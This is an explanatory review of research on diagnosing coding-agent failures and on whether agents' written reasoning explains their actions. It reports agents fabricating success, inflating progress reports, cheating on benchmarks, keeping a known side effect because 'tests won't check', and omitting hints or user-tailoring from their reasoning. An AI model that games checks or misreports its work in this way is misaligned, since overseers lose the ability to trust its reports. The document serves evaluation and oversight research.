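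In a demonstration, Claude Code wrote a plan to look for cheating in 200 successful runs on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent GitHub tasks. GPT-5.5 then scored each run from 1 to 10 for suspicious behaviour and gave its reasons. A reviewer could see, for example, that the plan left out failed runs and so couldn't show how often agents cheated and still failed. Users can switch off the approval step, which saves time but loses much of the benefit.

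A simple count can sometimes check an LLM's explanation of failures. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 points below the older GPT-5 Codex in the same framework. An LLM compared failed and successful runs of the same tasks and suggested that the newer model was running out of time. The timeout counts supported this explanation, since GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%.

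On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex was 7 points ahead. That is good evidence for the explanation, although those tasks may suit the newer model. Rerunning both models with a longer time limit would settle the question.

Links to the evidence help a reader catch false labels but not missed failures, because a run without a label has no passage to inspect. To catch more of these failures, NIST, the US standards agency, deliberately has reviewer models flag too much at first, such as every internet search, and people then remove the false alarms. The models return message numbers so that people can find each passage quickly, and NIST keeps the human labels to test later versions of the reviewer models.

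### What a study should publish

A study that uses an LLM judge should test the judge on the study's own failures and categories. Two people should label a random sample of runs without seeing the judge's labels, and the study should report how often they agree with each other and with the judge. At 87% agreement, the 95% confidence interval is about 82–91% for 200 runs, compared with 62–96% for 15 runs.

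A judge can agree with human labels overall and still get one category wrong nearly every time, so overall agreement isn't enough. A table comparing human labels with the judge's would give the detection and false-label rates for each category, which readers could use to correct the shares. Rare categories need extra attention, since 200 random runs would include only about six examples of a failure with a 3% share.

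One solution is to sample some groups more heavily and adjust for it afterwards. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build websites, games and other software, does this for its 214 annotated runs. If annotators read 2 of the 20 failures in a group, each counts as 10 in the analysis. A second reviewer labelled 32 of the runs before seeing the first reviewer's labels. Anything that couldn't be settled from the evidence stayed "unknown". The same design would work for checking a judge, with runs grouped by the judge's labels.

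The paper should also state which model was the judge, how much of the trace it saw and whether it had the reference patch. When a model labels its own failures, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in *SWE-Compass*, a second judge from another developer would be a useful check. Transect's tools can test whether the labels change when the categories are renamed but keep their definitions. If the labels change, the judge is partly responding to the names.

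Much of this would take little work for SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues must already have human labels, since they used them to choose the 20-step window. Publishing those labels alongside GPT-5's would show whether the 70% figure for tool use can be trusted.

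## Whether an agent's written reasoning explains its actions

Many failure labels, such as "misunderstood the issue", describe what an agent believed or intended. The model's written reasoning, if the log includes it, can help a reader find the mistaken idea behind a bad patch. It is weaker evidence of why an agent took an easy action, such as submitting its work, because a model can choose such an action without writing anything first.

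### A patch submitted without tests

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in how a program reads dates, then submits the patch without running any tests. It may have forgotten the tests, judged them unnecessary or believed that they couldn't run. The framework could also be responsible, since some frameworks have no testing stage. The actions are the same in each case, so anyone who picks an explanation from them alone is guessing.

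Now suppose the agent wrote "This is a small change, so I'll submit it" just before submitting. This suggests that it judged the tests unnecessary, but the model may habitually submit small patches untested and have added a reason that sounds sensible. The stated reason would then be a poor guide to the real cause.

Annotators can also infer more than the evidence supports. If the patch handles only one of the two date formats in the bug report, an annotator might record that the agent "misunderstood the issue". But the agent may have understood the report and lost track of the second format while editing, and the annotator can't tell which happened from the patch alone.

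Models sometimes act against information they have. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale. Its agents had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. When Qwen3-8B acted without writing any reasoning, it broke the rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the latest information in its history listed the file as locked, and nothing had changed since. When asked about such files in a related test, the model almost always answered correctly. An annotator who wrote "didn't know the file was locked" would probably have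 been wrong about most of these errors.

Zhao and colleagues' "false premise" label has better support in some runs than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "It seems I don't have sudo privileges", so the false premise is in the text. In the published steps of GPT-5's run in the wrong folder, the model never writes that it is inside the repository, and the annotators inferred that belief from what it did next.

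### Thoughts and actions in 120 coding runs

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examines whether agents' written reasoning matches their actions. Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 runs each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, including about ten successful runs per agent. They split every turn into a thought, an action and a result, and labelled about 14,000 pairs of these parts, such as a thought and the action that followed it.

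The table gives the share of actions that didn't fit the thought before them.

| Agent | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 4.8% |

One mismatch between reasoning and action prolonged a run of RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, until turn 38, although the correct patch was available at turn 6. The agent had found a plausible fix for a bug called Compress_13 and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. It also wrote at turn 5 that all the tests had passed and at turn 6 that the bug was still there.

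Bouzenia and Pradel conclude that a single mismatch can cause a failure, although they say their correlations don't establish causes. One of RepairAgent's 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of its 30 failed runs. That difference could be chance (p = 0.12), and the failed runs were also nearly twice as long, which gave them more opportunities for a mismatch. AutoCodeRover's 0% mismatch rate is based on only about 60 turns.

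How often an agent misread results didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. OpenHands misread 3.3% of results in failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, while RepairAgent misread a larger share in successful runs. For OpenHands, ignoring results was a better sign of failure. Its next thought ignored the result 7.4% of the time in failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones.

The low mismatch rates show that these agents usually did what they had just written, but not that the writing caused the action. An agent that chose an action first and then wrote a reason to suit it would also have a low mismatch rate.

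The measured rate of mismatches also depends on how researchers extract a decision from the text. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared a rule that looks for the last matching phrase with an explicit tag in which the agent states its decision, and the two rates differed about tenfold. With the tag, agents mostly carried out the decisions they stated, but they failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning.

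### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by giving the model a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual method. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

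An agent's written reasoning often doesn't explain its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yanda Chen and colleagues that models mentioned the hints they used in fewer than 20% of cases. But the paper on the professor hints argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a model might use the hint to decide which answer to check first, then give its real reasons for accepting that answer.

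Agents also receive information through their tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that information comes from a tool rather than from the user. They asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also saw evidence of the user's own view, worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output. An LLM judge then checked whether the model stated in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor its answer to that view.

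All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool. Among answers that matched the user's view, the drop ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the user's view from raw emails or browsing history than when it read a summary.

These differences may exaggerate how much the models left out. Each question has two sides, so an answer can match the user's view by chance, in which case the model made no decision to side with the user that its reasoning could record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the same model took no firm position without the evidence. But a model that takes a side in a later attempt could still match the user's view by chance. This matters most for models such as OLMo, which seldom followed the evidence from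 tools.

The results are still a reason for caution when reading agent traces, because most of what an agent learns during a run comes from tool output. Instructing models to name every source and explain its influence didn't reliably improve their records. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the records for user messages got worse.

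### Replacing the reasoning

Other experiments test whether changing an agent's reasoning changes its actions. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of the reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns everything after it. If the final answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tried a version of this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In 400 choices between a good and a bad action, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the bad one. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases, compared with 28.25% after the model was trained to compare actions.

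The first figure shows that the text strongly influenced the action. The second shows why a high score on such a test isn't always desirable. A model that notices and rejects a bad argument will seem less influenced by its written reasoning, although it may be reasoning better.

Okcu and colleagues combined the start of their model's reasoning from one position in the grid with the prompt from another. The model then gave the action from the copied reasoning an average probability of 60–67%, depending on how much they had copied, and its own original action only 13–17%. Adding a single sentence that recommended the model's second choice changed its preference in every case where it gave its eventual action a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

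They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text explicitly stated a decision, the choice had nearly always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before, so such statements often report a choice the model has already made. Earlier reasoning may still have shaped the choice, for example by describing a route that makes one direction the obvious next move.

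### Tasks that are hard to do without writing

The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that some tasks require it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. If the model can't reach the right action without this text, the text must help produce that action.

Mouseli and Moayedi designed their file task to require several such stages. The agent sees at the start which files are locked. It later sees messages that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work this out from the full history, which stays in view. If `beta.log` starts locked and its lock changes three times, the agent has to work through unlocked, locked and unlocked again.

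Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 1.4–2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it reasoned before each action, and in 22.8% when it did not. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 3.4–4.8% with reasoning and 15.2% without it. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers took 400 saved situations for each model and changed only the text before the next command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations per attempt | Qwen3.5-9B, violations per attempt |
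|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots of the same length as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| The model's reasoning from another run | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from between 25 and 128 attempts, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the last row is clearly different. Extra length didn't help, and even a correct list of locked files helped much less than reasoning that connected the list to the next action.

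Swapping the model's reasoning between two situations showed that its actions depended on that reasoning. The researchers wrote two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave the model the reasoning it had produced for the other version. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases when given its reasoning from the unlocked version, but never when given its reasoning from the locked version.

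When the lock had changed during the run, however, swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one case. The models seemed to follow the plan as a whole, so a reader who finds one false sentence in a trace can't assume that it caused the next action.

This helps reconcile the experiments. In the hint experiments, a model can copy the professor's answer without working anything out, so they test reasoning where the model needs it least. Tracing a value through several functions is more like the file task, because the model needs its reasoning to get the answer. Deciding to skip the tests takes little reasoning, so an agent's explanation for skipping them deserves less trust than its earlier analysis of the bug.

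### False claims behind faulty patches

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the full reasoning of four open-weight models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, run in mini-SWE-agent on 100 real coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. An LLM extracted 76,537 factual claims about the task from the reasoning, and an LLM agent checked each one against the original code, the task description and the documentation. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were false.

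False claims were almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones. At least one appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, and the two runs with the most, 128 each, both succeeded. Agents often corrected a false claim later or never relied on it. Someone who searches a failed run for a false claim will nearly always find one, whether or not it contributed to the failure.

To find the claims that did matter, the researchers first worked out how to repair each of the 188 failed patches, then searched the reasoning for false claims related to the fault. They found at least one for 127 patches (67.6%). In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to reject invalid settings and wrote that the program would call it automatically. But the program checked only the top-level settings, so it never called the method.

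They tested these links by restoring each run to just before submission, correcting the claim in a user message and asking the agent to revise its patch. The agent fixed the related fault in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%), but only 21 of the revised patches passed the benchmark. The others failed mostly because they had other faults or because the tests didn't cover the corrected behaviour.

The 89.0% figure is evidence that these claims pointed to repairable mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the false belief caused the fault, because the correction also told the agent where to look. The agent might have made the same repair even if the fault came from an editing slip. A fairer test would correct the claim when it first appeared, let the agent continue, and compare the result with reruns without the correction.

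The study also helps narrow down labels such as "misunderstood the issue". Of the agents' claims about what the task required, 5.5% were judged false, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work. These agents mostly understood the request and were more often wrong about the code or the fix. SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail, so vaguer bug reports might well produce more misunderstandings.

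### Agents' reports of their own progress

Some frameworks prompt the model to record how much of the task it has completed. In Gan and colleagues' web runs, GPT 5.5 updated this estimate after each action. In 18 of the 102 failed runs they classified, the model reported at least 80% completion at some point, and in seven of those it reported 100%.

None of the 40 runs whose progress the researchers verified had completed the task within 25 actions. But these 40 runs aren't the same group as the seven, so this doesn't show that all seven reports were false. Such a report can be largely right, as in the task about the drive to Bridgeport.

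The researchers could extract progress estimates for only 91 of the 165 tasks, so agents could have claimed full completion in more than seven failed runs. Even so, in most of the failed runs with an estimate, the agent never claimed to have finished. Agents on Terminal-Bench, by contrast, often fabricated success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, also found that the coding agents claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted them.

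A progress report therefore helps a reader find the step where an agent treated the work as finished, but the reader still has to check the page or the files to confirm that it was. The report can also affect the run, because the framework puts it in the next prompt. An agent that wrongly records a form as saved may later act on that record.

### When providers hide or summarize the reasoning

Wang and colleagues used only open-weight models because commercial providers typically don't release their models' full reasoning. Okcu, Mouseli and Gema and their colleagues also ran their experiments on open-weight models. It is uncertain how far the results apply to the strongest closed models.

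A summary can remove details that a reader needs. Suppose the full reasoning before the untested patch was "The tests need a database that isn't running. I could start it, but this is only one line." A summary might become "Submitting the one-line fix." From that summary alone, the reader couldn't tell whether the agent never considered the tests or remembered them and found an obstacle that the summary left out.

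In a case reported by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote JavaScript code with an unwanted side effect and kept it because "tests won't check". The patch passed. Without the written reasoning, the side effect would look like an oversight, but the reasoning strongly suggests that the model knew about it.

For some purposes, leaving out the reasoning matters less. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers that models had tailored to the user's view, with and without seeing the models' reasoning. With the reasoning, it scored a tailored answer above an untailored one 71–73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reasoning added only one or two percentage points when the view came from the user's message, and gave no clear benefit when it came from a tool. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained two to three points in every condition.

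Even a complete log can mislead a reader about what the agent remembered. The standard chat formats for the Qwen models that Mouseli and Moayedi tested remove earlier reasoning from the prompt at each turn. A model might write itself a reminder at step 4 to run the tests, and the log would keep it, but the model could no longer see it at step 30. If the model then skipped the tests, it would be misleading to say it forgot, because the framework had deleted the reminder from its prompt.

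### Testing a stated reason by replay

Many conclusions don't require the agent's written reasoning. The actions and their results show whether an agent opened the right file, repeated a command, ran the tests or saved a form. Mehtiyev and Assunção needed only this information for their results on early editing and validation.

An agent's purpose is much harder to recover than its actions. Ma and colleagues' mixed results on error rates suggest that you can't tell from frequent errors alone whether an agent was testing carefully or was confused. An annotator who can't see the agent's reasoning should write "submitted without running tests" rather than "forgot to run tests".

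Replay with altered reasoning could test some of the possible explanations. For the untested patch, researchers could restore the run to the moment before submission and continue it several times under each of these conditions:

| Change to the reasoning | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| None | How often the agent skips the tests anyway |
| Replace the stated reason with an irrelevant sentence | Whether the agent needed that reason to skip them |
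| Add the fact that the tests can run | Whether this information changes the decision |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | How much any added text changes the decision |

If researchers remove an agent's stated reason for skipping the tests and the agent skips them just as often, that reason probably wasn't the cause. The researchers would have to check that the model doesn't write the same reason again before it acts.

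The effect of adding text is harder to interpret than the effect of removing it. In the grid experiment, adding one sentence often changed the model's action even when the model had been almost certain, so an agent that runs the tests after a reminder may not have forgotten them. When a provider hides the reasoning, researchers can still add a reminder to a message or a tool result, but they can't remove a reason from the agent's reasoning to see whether it mattered.
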